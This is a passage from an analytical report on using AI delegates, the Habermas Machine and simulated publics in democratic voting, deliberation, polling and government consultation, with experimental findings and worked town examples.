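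The Borda count is therefore a sensible choice for the food charity, and Lee and colleagues used it. It is harder to defend for the town. In the example, 55 of the 100 residents put fourteen days first, but that option loses under the Borda count even when the predictions are perfect. If the council chose the Borda count because its model makes mistakes, it would be changing the rule for winning to suit the model, and the majority could fairly complain. The winner can also depend on which losing options are listed. In a five-option example from Noothigattu and colleagues, removing two losing options changes the Borda winner.

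The theorem also assumes that errors about one voter are independent of errors about another. This is plausible when a program learns each person's weights separately, using that person's own choices. It is less plausible when delegates run on the same language model, because they may share its mistakes, as simulated survey respondents do.

### Augmented democracy in Brazil

Supporters of augmented democracy want to give each citizen a software agent that could vote on individual policies. In an election, a voter who likes one candidate's tax policy and another's environmental policy has to choose one whole programme. Few people have time to study each policy, but an agent could do it for them.

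In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested part of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with facts such as their age, education and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from those facts alone.

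The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2, predicted voters' choices correctly 76.7% of the time. The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. They made four comparisons for each model, one for each combination of the voter's orientation and the candidate whose policy the voter chose. The models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. So the models had learned something about people's preferences beyond their party loyalties.

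The researchers tested how well a small sample could reproduce each policy's win rate (how often it won its comparisons) among all 267 volunteers. A sample of 5%, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in win rates. When a model trained on the same sample predicted the choices of some of the remaining volunteers, the figure rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the model's predictions raised the figure by only seven to ten percentage points.

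This is a good result for evidential use, since a council that could afford to interview only a few people might learn more by adding a model. It is a weaker result for voting, because even the best model would have cast nearly one vote in four wrongly. All six models were also less accurate for conservatives, centrists and people without a college education. If every agent had one vote, these voters would be formally equal to everyone else, but their agents would more often vote against their preferences. In some tests, reversing the order of the two policies changed a model's choice more than 30% of the time. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for full-scale augmented democracy. Newer models might do better, especially if they learn from a citizen's own past choices.

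### Delegates that deliberate

On Habermolt, a public website launched by 2026, AI agents write opinions, propose joint statements and vote on them for users, who can be absent. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) call this "AI-delegated deliberation" in *HABERMOLT*. In the Habermas Machine, an earlier system, people write the opinions and judge the statements themselves.

A user starts by chatting with her agent, which keeps notes on her values in a document called its memory. At intervals she chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that its memory of her is sufficient. It writes a short opinion in her name, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the statements agents have proposed. The site combines the rankings using the Schulze method, one of the pairwise-majority rules that Kahng and colleagues found vulnerable to prediction errors.

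Deliberations have no fixed end, and agents can add statements at any time. The site places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it, so until then part of each user's ballot reflects neither her own view nor a prediction of it. She can edit or withdraw anything her agent has written, change its rankings or rewrite its memory, and the site then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows her one recent action that looks likely to misrepresent her.

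When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. They measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, using a scale on which identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, and those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic scored 0.649. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the comparison is rough. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The most likely explanation is that the language model's own habits fill the gaps in its information about a user, which would mean that the agents' errors are not independent.

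The researchers also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods. For each agent, a language model used the agent's notes and opinion to judge which of two statements better represented the user. Habermolt's statements beat a simple baseline in 62% of decisive comparisons according to one judge model and 93% according to another. They ranked as the most representative but were vague, averaging 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how easily someone could act on them. These results call for caution because the judges differed widely and nobody asked the users whether the statements represented them.

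A few users described what their agents had got wrong. Several softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure" in a description of AI. The instructions for writing opinions may have encouraged this overstatement, because they tell the agent to state a clear position and forbid phrases such as "on the other hand". One user rejected a passage, saying, "I don't even know what this is saying."

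### What the appointment covers

A resident who appoints a model as her delegate gives actual consent. A shareholder who appoints a proxy is generally bound by the proxy's vote, even if she would have voted differently, as long as the proxy follows her instructions. A model's mistaken vote could bind the resident in the same way. The model's authority would come from the appointment, and its accuracy would be a reason to appoint or keep it.

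A resident who appoints a model to vote for her needs to know what kind of representative it will be. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that researchers usually judge AI representatives by how closely they match people's own answers. A representative could instead act as a trustee, voting for what is best for a person even when she would vote otherwise. For example, the resident might support the housing rule because the housing office is slow, while her trustee might oppose it because she is likely to need an appeal one day. Either choice of representative is reasonable, but a trustee is harder to supervise because a vote she disagrees with may be what she appointed it to cast.

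Consent to a delegate covers new questions more easily when they resemble the old ones. The food charity's participants knew that their models would compare recipients on a short list of features they had discussed, so each new donation called for the same kind of decision. A Habermolt user accepts a much wider range of topics, and her agent decides which ones it has enough information about. The agent may write that she has no clear position, which is better than inventing one. But if she chatted with it about climate policy and it later votes on appeals deadlines, she seems to have agreed to that vote only in the most general sense. That general permission still counts, but the agent would be relying on it where its predictions are probably weakest.

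People also change their minds, and a model won't reflect the change unless someone updates it. Thirteen of the food charity's participants answered 50 to 100 further questions to update their models. Eight others dropped out early because their jobs or schedules had changed, yet the final system used all 23 models. This did no harm in a test on past donations, but in a working system a former volunteer's model could keep directing food for years after she had lost touch with the charity. Setting an expiry date on each model's appointment would prevent this, but people would have to renew the appointments.

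The rights to inspect, correct and dismiss a delegate are the best reply to the charge that it takes away a person's last word, which Enoch calls sovereignty. If a resident can see how her delegate intends to vote and overrule it, she still has her share of the final decision. On Habermolt, users have most of these rights but seldom use them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Updating an agent's memory also affects only its future contributions and leaves similar mistakes in past ones. Low and colleagues note that the more deliberations an agent joins, the more of these mistakes a user has to find and fix herself.

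Citizens could get worse over time at supervising the models that vote for them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns of "political deskilling", in which citizens who trust their digital twins stop trying to understand what they are voting on. They would still have the right to overrule a twin but would no longer know enough to do so well.

Elected politicians raise many of the same problems. They vote on issues that never came up in the campaign, most voters don't follow what they do, and nobody can dismiss them immediately over one bad vote. A digital delegate could be an improvement in these respects. But a politician votes in public, where journalists and opponents look for mistakes, and has to answer for the result. Each digital delegate represents one person, who may be the only one able to notice that it has misrepresented her. If thousands of delegates make the same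 mistake because they run on the same model, each user sees at most the mistake her own delegate made.

### People who never appointed a delegate

A resident can appoint a delegate to vote for her, but that gives it no authority over her neighbours. If delegates' votes decide the housing rule, the result also binds people who voted in person, people who did not vote and people who object to machines voting. Their acceptance of ordinary majority rule doesn't obviously extend to votes cast by delegates. The town would first have to decide, perhaps in a referendum, whether delegates may vote and on what subjects. Voters sometimes reject such proposals. Gudiño and colleagues recount that an "AI Mayor" candidate in Tama City, near Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022.

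A delegate assigned by default votes on a prediction of what a resident wants, though she has not consented to it and may not know it exists. The council might still want to assign one to every resident who has not chosen one, because otherwise people with the time and confidence to set one up would have more influence. Leaving the other residents out has the same drawback as low turnout in any election, but it does not treat their silence as agreement.

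The families who eat the donated food were the people most affected by the food project, but they had no models. Lee and colleagues explained that the charity lacked the families' contact details and that the families knew little about how donations reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. The participants were also almost all white. The system sent more food to poor areas than the dispatchers had, so the families probably would have benefited, but other people's consent to their own models cannot count as the families' permission. Lee and colleagues planned to include the families in later versions.

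Delegation can also concentrate power. Under liquid democracy, voters may hand their votes to someone they trust, who can pass them on to someone else. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests this as a model for delegating to AI agents, but warns that one capable agent could collect votes from many people. It also cites two experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted and got worse results than under ordinary majority voting. If a resident delegates to a neighbour's agent because the neighbour knows about housing, her vote may end up with a company's agent she has never heard of.

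In a safer design, each delegate would draft and explain a vote, and the council would count it only after the resident confirmed it. She would then be voting herself, with help. Confirmation would use up much of the time delegation was supposed to save, so designers might prefer to count the draft unless she objects within, say, fourteen days. A resident in hospital when the notice arrives would then lose her vote, just as an applicant in hospital could lose her appeal under the housing rule.

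## The Habermas Machine and its human vote

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine also runs elections using predicted rankings, but people write its input opinions and vote on the statements it produces. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which was built to find a statement that members of a small group would endorse despite their different views. The researchers named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, crediting him with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

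### From private opinions to a group statement

Each group has about five members, who never talk to one another. They receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spend five minutes writing their opinions in private. The arrangement copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each side separately before proposing something all sides might accept.

A language model then uses all the opinions to write 16 versions of a group statement. A second language model, the reward model, takes one participant's opinion and one draft and produces a score that estimates how strongly that participant would agree with the draft. DeepMind trained it on rankings by earlier participants to give higher scores to the drafts they had preferred. If two drafts score *r* and *s* for the same participant, the model's probability that the participant prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*s*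 − *r*)). This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when *r* is one point higher than *s*.

The system turns each participant's scores into a predicted ranking and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, the pairwise-majority rule that Habermolt also uses. If the head-to-head results form a cycle, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that link the drafts. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that would stop near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

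Up to this point, no participant has seen a draft. The system repeats the simulated election to get a handful of winners (four, according to Revel and Pénigaud), which the participants rate and rank. The Schulze method now combines their real rankings. Each participant writes a private criticism of the winning statement, the models use the criticisms to write and select revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

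### A group of three

Suppose Amina, Ben and Carol use a small version of the machine to discuss the town's housing rule. Amina is waiting for a flat and wants quick decisions. Ben used to work in the housing office and distrusts the software. Carol worries about both cost and mistakes. The drafting model writes three statements. One would let the service reject applications but give applicants thirty days to appeal, one would have an official check every rejection, and one holds that the town should balance speed with fairness. The reward model gives them these scores:

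| | Thirty days to appeal | Official checks | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Carol | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

The balance draft wins both comparisons, although it commits the town to nothing. Ben and Carol score it above the thirty-day draft, and Amina and Carol score it above the official check.

Carol's predicted ranking decides the result, but the model's scores for her two favourite drafts imply only a 55% chance that she prefers the balance draft. The system discards this uncertainty when it converts the scores into rankings. If she prefers the draft that allows thirty days to appeal, that draft should have won both its comparisons by two to one, and the group may never see it.

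The counting rule can change which draft wins even if every score is right. If the scores were added up, the thirty-day draft would win by 2.4 to 2.2. Choosing the draft with the highest score from its least satisfied reader would favour the balance draft again. DeepMind tried both kinds of rule in a 2022 predecessor of the machine. Tessler and several of the same researchers discuss the change to rankings in a follow-up paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Adding scores assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate.

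Suppose the three read the balance draft. Ben complains that it leaves out who would catch the software's mistakes, and Amina complains that it wouldn't speed up her application. A revised draft might let the service decide quickly, allow thirty days for appeals, and have an official review the case of any rejected applicant who doesn't reply. None of the three had proposed this, and it would protect an applicant who was in hospital when the rejection letter came.

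### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the machine in experiments with a total of 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

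That is a modest lead over amateurs, and neither side could use criticisms to revise its statement. But the machine took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Its statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators', and longer statements tended to get better ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

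In the three main test cohorts, 1,692 people used the full procedure. To measure how united each group was, Tessler and colleagues took the percentage of members on one side of an issue and subtracted the percentage on the other. The average rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side raises the figure by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five groups. In one cohort, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

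Another 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups did not become more united. This suggests that reading other people's views was not enough. These participants could not question or answer one another either, so the result does not show how the machine compares with a conversation. Opinions converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from caucus mediation and may not require the machine.

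To measure how much minority views influenced the statements, the researchers used a program to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then estimated each side's weight in the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. They had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism raised their influence above their share of the group. The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in people's own ratings of their positions.

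People's views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Among groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. A group's statement could therefore include a dissenter's view even as fewer members shared it. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people had moved simply because they saw more statements on the majority's side.

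The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. The non-profit Sortition Foundation recruited them to match the UK population by age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage, so it was much more limited than an ordinary citizens' assembly, but a poll taken beforehand would have put the majority on the other side of the asylum question.

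### If nobody voted at the end

The experiments give councils a good reason to show people the machine's predicted winner before accepting it, even though skipping that step would save time. Participants had objections that the models had not worked out from their original opinions. In the main cohorts, they preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time, even though the initial statement had won both a simulated election and a real one. To test whether they favoured it just because it came later, after they had put in more work, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the criticisms. The statements that used the criticisms still ranked higher.

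A better model might predict the criticisms too, and the council could then simulate every round. It might get the same final statement without residents going through the process that produced it. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of discussions. In two-thirds of them, they thought the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. They would presumably have kept their old views if they had never read a statement. The council would therefore have an accurate account of views that residents would probably not hold without a discussion.

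Without real votes, it would also be hard to notice when the reward model began to fail. It was trained on people's rankings, and only new rankings can show whether it still works on a new subject or population.

Even perfect accuracy would not settle whose statement it was. Revel and Pénigaud argue that an AI summary of a group's views gets its democratic legitimacy from people's freedom to endorse or reject it. On Habermolt, agents write the opinions and cast the votes, so users keep this freedom only if they intervene. With the Habermas Machine, participants vote themselves, and the statement becomes the group's own when they accept it.

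### The power to choose the drafts

Participants can rank only the drafts that the predictions select. If each of four simulated elections starts with 16 drafts, people see four of the 64. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. Filtering the drafts this way spares people a lot of reading, but it also strongly affects the result.

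The human vote can't correct a mistake that keeps a good draft off the ballot. If the model predicts Carol's preferences wrongly, she will honestly rank the balance draft against the others on the ballot and never learn that a better one existed. Running the simulated election again may not help, because the model can repeat the same error about her each time. A draft can also win because the model overestimates its support, and this becomes more likely as the number of drafts grows.

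The Knight First Amendment Institute paper warns that the reward model could make more of these errors for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They would still have an equal vote at the end, but less influence over what they were voting on. The drafting model also limits the options, since the researchers ensured only that it did not produce the same draft twice. If a view is missing from every draft, participants cannot vote for it under any voting rule.

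The paper suggests showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct any errors, and asking further questions when a prediction is uncertain. Carol's 55% would be an obvious case for a question. The system could also account for this uncertainty when counting the predicted votes. These ideas are sensible, but checking 16 predictions would take much of the time that the filter saves.

Another approach is to select drafts for their variety. Revel and Pénigaud describe Generative Social Choice, which produces several statements and aims to give every large enough group with shared views one that represents it. With 100 people and five statements, any like-minded group of 20 should get one. The method still relies on a model to predict which statements each person would support, but a minority would be more likely to find one on the ballot that it could vote for.

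A council could also add one randomly chosen draft to every ballot, without marking it. If residents often preferred it to the predicted winners, the council would know that the filter was discarding good drafts. This test would take almost no extra work.

### Agreement as the goal

Some philosophers and political theorists object to the machine's purpose as well as its accuracy. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but raises concerns about the kind of agreement it would produce and about people's practical autonomy. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's reading of Habermas, which is that people who reason together must be open to agreement, but agreement is not the purpose of their discussion. On this reading, Amina and Ben's deliberation has not failed if they still disagree but clearly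 understand why.

Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the political choices built into the machine's design. Participants write two short texts and judge two sets of statements, always alone, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Palomo Hernández calls them "political patients" who supply the machine with material. The process also counts as successful only if it ends in agreement, whereas Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and thought every political decision should stay open to challenge.

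The point about isolation is hard to answer because deliberation is supposed to involve giving reasons to other people. Ben gives his reasons to a model, which may or may not pass them on to Amina. The follow-up paper concedes that the design leaves out much of the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet. It also lists privacy as an advantage, since people may be more candid when nobody can judge them. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the experimental findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

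Some of Palomo Hernández's other objections are weaker. The machine uses rankings and the Schulze method, but Palomo Hernández says it follows a utilitarian idea of fairness by choosing whatever maximises total predicted agreement, which was a rule in its 2022 predecessor. Palomo Hernández also objects that a language model wrote the questions, starting from the designers' examples, and that the designers then removed questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. The objection cites the political theorist Robert Dahl's requirement that the members of a democracy control its agenda. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but as Palomo Hernández acknowledges, a group could use the machine on questions it had chosen itself.

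Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer on consensus. They accept that different views may persist after deliberation, and they note that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a disagreement. In the follow-up paper, such a statement could say that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. But the reward model was trained to predict how much people would agree with a draft, so an accurate account of a bitter dispute could easily lose to a pleasant, vague one, as in Carol's group. Participants could record strong disagreement with a statement, but the procedure gave the group no way to reject every statement.

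Palomo Hernández and a colleague, Oleart, have also argued that treating democracy's troubles as technical problems depoliticises them. Zaghouani reports that they think it also cuts out the organisations that stand between citizens and government. In the town, a tenants' union could bargain with the council over the housing rule, threaten to campaign against it and keep up the pressure after losing, which five strangers writing to a machine in private cannot do. The follow-up paper replies that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people may criticise, change or reject, and that the machine should not produce binding policies on its own. This is a good answer if the council keeps talking to the union, but a council with a machine-written statement and a high endorsement score may be tempted to stop.

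Google's involvement is another reason for suspicion. Palomo Hernández suggests that research on socially useful AI also works as marketing and may weaken demands for regulation. That could well be true without making the results wrong. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance and released their data, so others can check them.

Zaghouani's own proposal would give participants more power over the text. They could trace each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, partly by removing a contribution and seeing what the model writes without it. Anyone could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and people from small groups would be allowed more challenges than others. The final text would need explicit human ratification, with a right of veto, so the final vote would be more than a quality check. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works with large groups.

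### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, argues that democratic reforms struggle to achieve political equality, inclusion and deliberation together, a problem known as Fishkin's trilemma. Political equality means that everyone's voice or vote counts equally, inclusion that as many people as possible use theirs, and deliberation that they consider the issue carefully. A mass referendum provides equality and inclusion but little deliberation. An online forum may be open to everyone and have plenty of discussion, but organised groups can dominate it. A deliberative poll gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but only a few hundred people can attend.

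The Knight First Amendment Institute paper asks whether AI mediation could ease it. No human mediator could combine a thousand written opinions in a reasonable time, but a language model can read them all at once. The experiments, though, used groups of about five. The paper warns that in large groups, seeking the widest endorsement might produce short, bland statements. People would also struggle to check whether a statement drawn from a thousand opinions contained views that nobody had expressed.

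The paper's most promising solution is to work in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table. It would then do the same across each group of ten tables, and finally across the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over a single large summary. But suppose one person at each table objects that applicants might be in hospital when the letter comes. If every table's statement leaves out that objection, the first round loses a concern shared by 100 people. The machine gave minorities extra weight in groups of five, so this may not happen, but nobody has tested it.

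Simulating everyone's opinions and votes would not solve the trilemma. A model can represent a whole town equally and give each simulated resident any amount of time to deliberate, but inclusion in Fishkin's sense requires people to use their voice or vote, and in a simulation none of them would. As tested, the Habermas Machine lets people respond quickly to one another's views and gives them an equal vote on the result, but it lacks the direct exchange that a deliberative poll provides.

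### Endorsing a statement and consenting to a policy

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments gave real endorsements, while the council's forecast only predicts them. But the participants did not consent to any policy, because the experiments asked them whether they personally agreed with a statement. A person can agree that the town should balance speed with fairness and still oppose every rule the council might write to achieve it. Even a more specific statement might omit the appeals deadline, the part an applicant would most want to refuse.

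"Common ground" is also a weaker idea than it may sound. The follow-up paper takes the term from linguistics, where it means whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Ben may accept the balance statement as a basis for further talks. If the council took his acceptance as permission to introduce the service, it would be treating a step in the negotiation as the outcome.

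Ben might also have answered differently if the result had been binding. The participants were in a paid study, and no law depended on what they wrote. The paper acknowledges that the machine depends on people being sincere, and that some might learn to manipulate it with repeated use. With homes at stake, Ben could exaggerate his opposition to try to pull the next draft towards his side.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) classifies democratic processes by how much power an authority gives up to them. A process may inform the authority's decision, produce a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it, or make a decision that the authority cannot veto. A group statement about the housing rule would normally only inform the council. For the statement to have more power, its wording would have to be precise enough to carry out,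 and the council would have to commit in advance to the result. The five people, or 200, who endorsed it would also need some procedure that gave them the right to decide for the rest of the town.

The town's residents could still use the machine to work out a detailed rule, which the council could then put to a binding referendum for ratification. The machine would only help with drafting, and the rule's authority would come from the referendum. Its predictions would still have influenced which rule reached the voters, so residents should be able to put forward a draft that the machine had not selected. The ballot would also need to let people vote no, an option the experiments did not offer their groups.

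## Simulated publics in news, campaigns and government consultation

In the Habermas Machine experiments, people wrote the opinions and cast the final votes. News outlets, campaigns and a few public bodies have already used simulated publics, which leave out both steps.

### A poll with no respondents

On 19 March 2026 the American news site Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the founder of a maternal health centre at the non-profit Heartland Forward. The centre was starting a campaign to halve maternal deaths in the United States within five years. The interview cited findings that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, which supported Walton's case for working through the states. The findings came from Aaru, a New York company that questions AI personas instead of people, but Axios did not at first explain this. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) recounts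 the criticism that the omission drew. Axios now describes Aaru as an AI simulation firm, and an editor's note records the change.

Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), the document behind the story, was not much clearer. It presents the results as the views of "Americans" and "respondents", and explains only at the end that Aaru simulated thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. It puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and trust in nurses at 52.1%. Silicon samples are often off by more than three points, so a survey of real people might have found no majority. The document also claims that Aaru's method avoids bias and respondent fatigue. Simulation does avoid fatigue, but the simulated answers can still be biased.

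Some of the figures make no sense as answers from personas. Nearly 60% of respondents supposedly reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Personas have no experience of childbirth and no one close to them, so the figure can only be an estimate of what real people would report.

Heartland Forward also reported that 78.8% of Americans support more federal funding to reduce maternal deaths and that 79.2% support employers providing paid maternity leave. Both figures are predicted endorsements. They may well be close to the truth, since both policies sound popular, but a legislator who read them under the heading "The public is ready to act" would reasonably think that many voters had expressed this support.

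The numbers kept spreading after the correction. On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the document's finding that 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious issue. It attributed the figure to Heartland Forward and did not mention Aaru or simulation. Anyone who quotes a figure like this can easily leave out where it came from.

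Clear labels would prevent this kind of mistake. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, from the 2024 British general election, described its participants as AI personas and warned that they could not fully replicate human decisions. After reading statements from local candidates, four in five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. Few real voters are so easily persuaded, so a reader who knew the method could discount the result.

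Some specialists want to go further and stop calling such results polls. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that silicon sampling only predicts what a poll would find and produces no new data. The polling site 50+1 leaves simulated results out of its averages, partly because they would add a model's bias without cancelling the errors of actual polls. A forecast of a poll can still be useful, but its users need to know that nobody answered the questions.

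### Synthetic focus groups in campaigns

A campaign that tests slogans on personas does not claim anyone's permission, and real voters still decide the election. If the simulation is wrong, much of the harm falls on the campaign itself. According to Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling*, simulation lets a campaign ask questions that nobody has posted about online, get more data on groups too small to survey well, and follow up any answer immediately. But simulated answers tend to be least accurate for new questions and small groups.

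*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) considers when a party could use personas in place of a focus group, where a moderator typically leads six to ten people in a discussion lasting up to two hours. Focus groups have their own weaknesses. One confident person can dominate the discussion, people may hide unpopular opinions, and retirees and students are easier to recruit than people with busy jobs. Personas are cheaper, and a party can question them again the same evening.

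Novelli and colleagues' advice depends mainly on what the party wants to learn. If it wants to see how people make sense of an issue together, they always require a human group. Personas tend to be too agreeable, drift out of character and suppress minority views, so they are a poor guide to how real people would influence one another. If the party only wants to compare messages, whether it may use a simulation depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how closely the personas are based on data about real voters. A generic chatbot persona may be good enough for internal brainstorming. In the riskiest cases, a simulation can suggest what to test, but the party should check the result with people before acting on it.

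Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that some decisions, such as whether a party should enter an alliance, are too risky to base on a simulated group. He added that language models tend to miss outliers, who can have a lot of influence in politics. A simulation of the town could easily leave out one angry tenant who might persuade a whole street to oppose the housing rule.

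Novelli and colleagues also warn about "results shopping", in which someone commissions simulations until one produces the result they want. Parties already leak convenient findings from human focus groups, but simulations increase the temptation because an extra one costs almost nothing, while ten human groups cost roughly ten times as much as one. Novelli and colleagues' guidelines help strategists who want accurate findings, but can do little to stop someone who only wants support for their side of an internal dispute.

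Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas about a broader concern, that politicians might ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. The Axios story is a small example, since Americans read in it a simulation's estimate of what they believe. People often adjust their views to what they think others believe, so a mistaken forecast could become more accurate because people heard it.

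### What governments have done

There is little evidence that governments use simulated publics much. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes a growing trend but names no government that is part of it. The co-founder of a polling company that builds synthetic respondents told Key that there is "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Ben Warner of Electric Twin complains about how hard it is to sell to the British government. These statements are fairly credible because companies usually have an incentive to exaggerate their government business.

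Around 2022, before chatbots became popular, the Japanese city of Fukuyama, which has about 460,000 people, wanted to slow its population decline. The city reports that it worked with Kyoto University and Hitachi to simulate 20,000 possible futures for one persona, a working mother in a two-income household. They looked for the future in which she would be most satisfied after 30 years, then identified what the city had to improve within 10, 15 and 25 years to reach it. The city then strengthened several programmes by encouraging fathers to take parental leave, supporting children's cafeterias and alternative schools, and reopening a family advice desk in a commercial centre.

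These are sensible policies, and a city worried about its birth rate might have chosen them anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the simulation contributed. The simulation also predicted satisfaction rather than endorsement. A working mother might be happier in 30 years because of a policy she would vote against today. A single persona also can't show disagreement among working mothers.

Other Japanese examples are more cautious. Matsumoto's *Report of Group A* describes an unnamed local government whose staff ask AI-generated citizen personas how certain kinds of people might react to a situation. The staff do not base policy on the answers, and they still survey residents. Taniguchi and Takenaka (2025) studied a workshop in the town of Higashikagura, where residents, mostly young teenagers, used ChatGPT while discussing a plan for 2050. At first they mainly described everyday problems,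 but after questioning ChatGPT they began to combine its ideas with their own and propose policies for the future.

Taniguchi and Takenaka suggest that AI could also speak for people who are absent, including people of the future. A resident of 2050 can't attend a meeting in 2025, so a simulation neither takes away her chance to speak nor gives her one. The teenagers taking part would hear a model's guess about what she might want. Taniguchi and Takenaka recommend keeping the discussion centred on the participants.

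Key cites a *Spectator* report that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. No known decision depended on them. The better-documented British tools analyse what real people have written. *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the Scottish Government used one called Consult to sort responses to a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Scottish officials also read every response themselves and agreed with the tool most of the time, according to Government Transformation's *Government trials AI to cut £20m Consultation costs and save 75,000 workdays*.

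A planning service in the Cambridge area gives respondents more control. Its software summarises each person's comment on the local plan as they submit it. According to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), they can amend the summary before the councils receive it. Respondents can therefore correct a summary that misrepresents them, but when a model invents a comment, there is no respondent to correct it.

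### The Shin-Kori simulation

In September 2026, Jang and colleagues reported a direct test of simulated consultation, in which they put simulated citizens through a shorter version of South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The human panel in 2017, which could question experts during its three-day session, had recommended resuming construction.

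The researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. They chose records that matched the panel's mix of initial opinions, ages and sexes. Each agent's description contained the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of the arguments on both sides and answered again. They then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. The researchers repeated this with six language models and calculated the percentage of agents who favoured resuming construction, counting only those who took a side.

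| Stage | Real panel | Lowest of six simulations | Highest of six simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% | 89.0% |
| After study materials | 59.3% | 34.0% | 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% | 49.1% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction. Even the closest was ten points below the real result. A forecast that simply repeated the first survey's result would have been off by only about two points.

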